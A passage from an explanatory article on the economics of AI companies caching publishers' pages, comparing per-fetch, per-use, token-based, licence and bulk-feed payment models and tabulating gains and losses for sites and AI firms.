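|---|---|---|---|
| 200 per hour | $48 | 48 cents | 1 cent |
| 1 per 10 hours | 2.4 cents | 2.3 cents | 0.7 cents |

A popular article loses almost all of its income, while an obscure one keeps most of it if the copy is stored only briefly. The AI company chooses how long to store copies, so it largely decides how much it pays.

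The newspaper could raise its price to about a dollar per fetch, which would restore the $48 a day if the service kept fetching every half hour. But the service could cut that bill by 98% by keeping each copy of the article for a day, which would give readers older answers. A dollar would also be far too much for an obscure article that the service uses once.

To qualify for the safe harbour in the U.S. Code, a cache must restrict a paid page largely to users who have met the site's condition for access, which gives publishers some leverage. If a newspaper requires a payment for every reader, a service that pays once and serves 100 customers would probably not qualify.

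### Payment per use, licences and feeds

Under payment per use, the AI company would pay for every answer that draws on a page. The newspaper's income would then depend on its readership, and the AI company wouldn't save on fees by keeping an old copy. But uses are hard to count. In Cloudflare's account of agent payments, Galilee and colleagues write that every paid interaction leaves a receipt, so a publisher can prove which agent fetched which page. Reusing a stored copy leaves no receipt because it involves no interaction with the publisher. The publisher would have to trust the AI company's figures or pay for an audit, and the two sides would need to agree on whether to count a page that the model read but didn't use.

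Bandara and colleagues reject charging for every query and propose subscriptions measured in tokens. An agent would pay about what the person it represents would pay, and a free tier would limit the rate of requests. This could work well for long documents, where a flat price per page makes little sense. But if the site counts tokens only as it sends them, an agent can store the text and reread it without paying again, as it can when sites charge per fetch. To prevent this, the count would have to include every time a model reads the stored text.

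A licence with a fixed fee avoids counting. It can also require the AI company to delete withdrawn pages or pass on corrections within an hour, which publishers can't enforce with a header that the company ignores. The drawback is that local papers, unlike national ones, probably lack the bargaining power to negotiate with each AI company.

Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway is meant to help such publishers by letting them charge agents without a separate contract. Agents can pay through x402, an open payment standard. Galilee and colleagues suggest that a recipe site could become profitable at "a fraction of a cent per fetch", but they give no price list and don't discuss stored copies. At that price, the site would be profitable only if a large share of the answers led to a new fetch.

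With a bulk feed, such as the ones Wikimedia sells, the customer pays for a collection and its updates, and is expected to keep a copy and reuse it. The publisher gives up income that grows with the number of answers in return for a lower load on its servers.

### Gains and losses

| Replica | The original site | The AI company or laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Stored page | Less load, but fewer visits and advert views, no record of reuse and little control over corrections | Saves fetches and fees, but pays for storage and takes on copyright risk |
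| Recorded site | Serves a few recording sessions instead of thousands of practice runs, usually unpaid | Gets realistic pages, but holds copies of the site's text, images and code |
| Rebuilt site | No practice traffic, but somebody else sells the imitation | Can train without blocks, but pays for construction and risks claims over names and design |
| Model-generated site | No practice traffic once the model has its training data | Needs no copy of each site, but pays for computing and bears any risk from the training data |

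How much a site loses when agents use stored copies of its pages depends mainly on how it makes money. A railway earns its income from tickets, so it loses little when a chatbot correctly answers a question about luggage. A newspaper funded by adverts loses income when a chatbot's answer replaces a visit. Bandara and colleagues report that by mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler collected 73,000 pages for every visitor that Anthropic sent to a website. The ratio shows how little traffic publishers received in return, but it exaggerates the loss from answers alone, because much AI crawling gathers training data and was never likely to send visitors.

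Because reuse of a cached copy doesn't appear in the newspaper's log, its editors also can't tell which articles AI users care about or what a licence is worth. If the newspaper corrects a false claim about somebody, it may keep receiving complaints about AI answers based on the old version.

CDNs benefit from sharing because fewer repeated requests reach them. Chen and colleagues say AI companies also benefit, because they make fewer fetches when they ignore short expiry times. The answers users get may be cheaper to produce but also out of date.

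Small public-interest sites could gain the most. The Community Science Institute, whose server slowed down under AI traffic, wants people to use its water quality data, and an organisation like this has little advertising income to lose. But copies kept for half an hour would hardly help it, because few of its pages are probably requested again within that time. It would gain more if AI companies kept its older measurements for weeks, or downloaded the whole collection once and then fetched only new readings.
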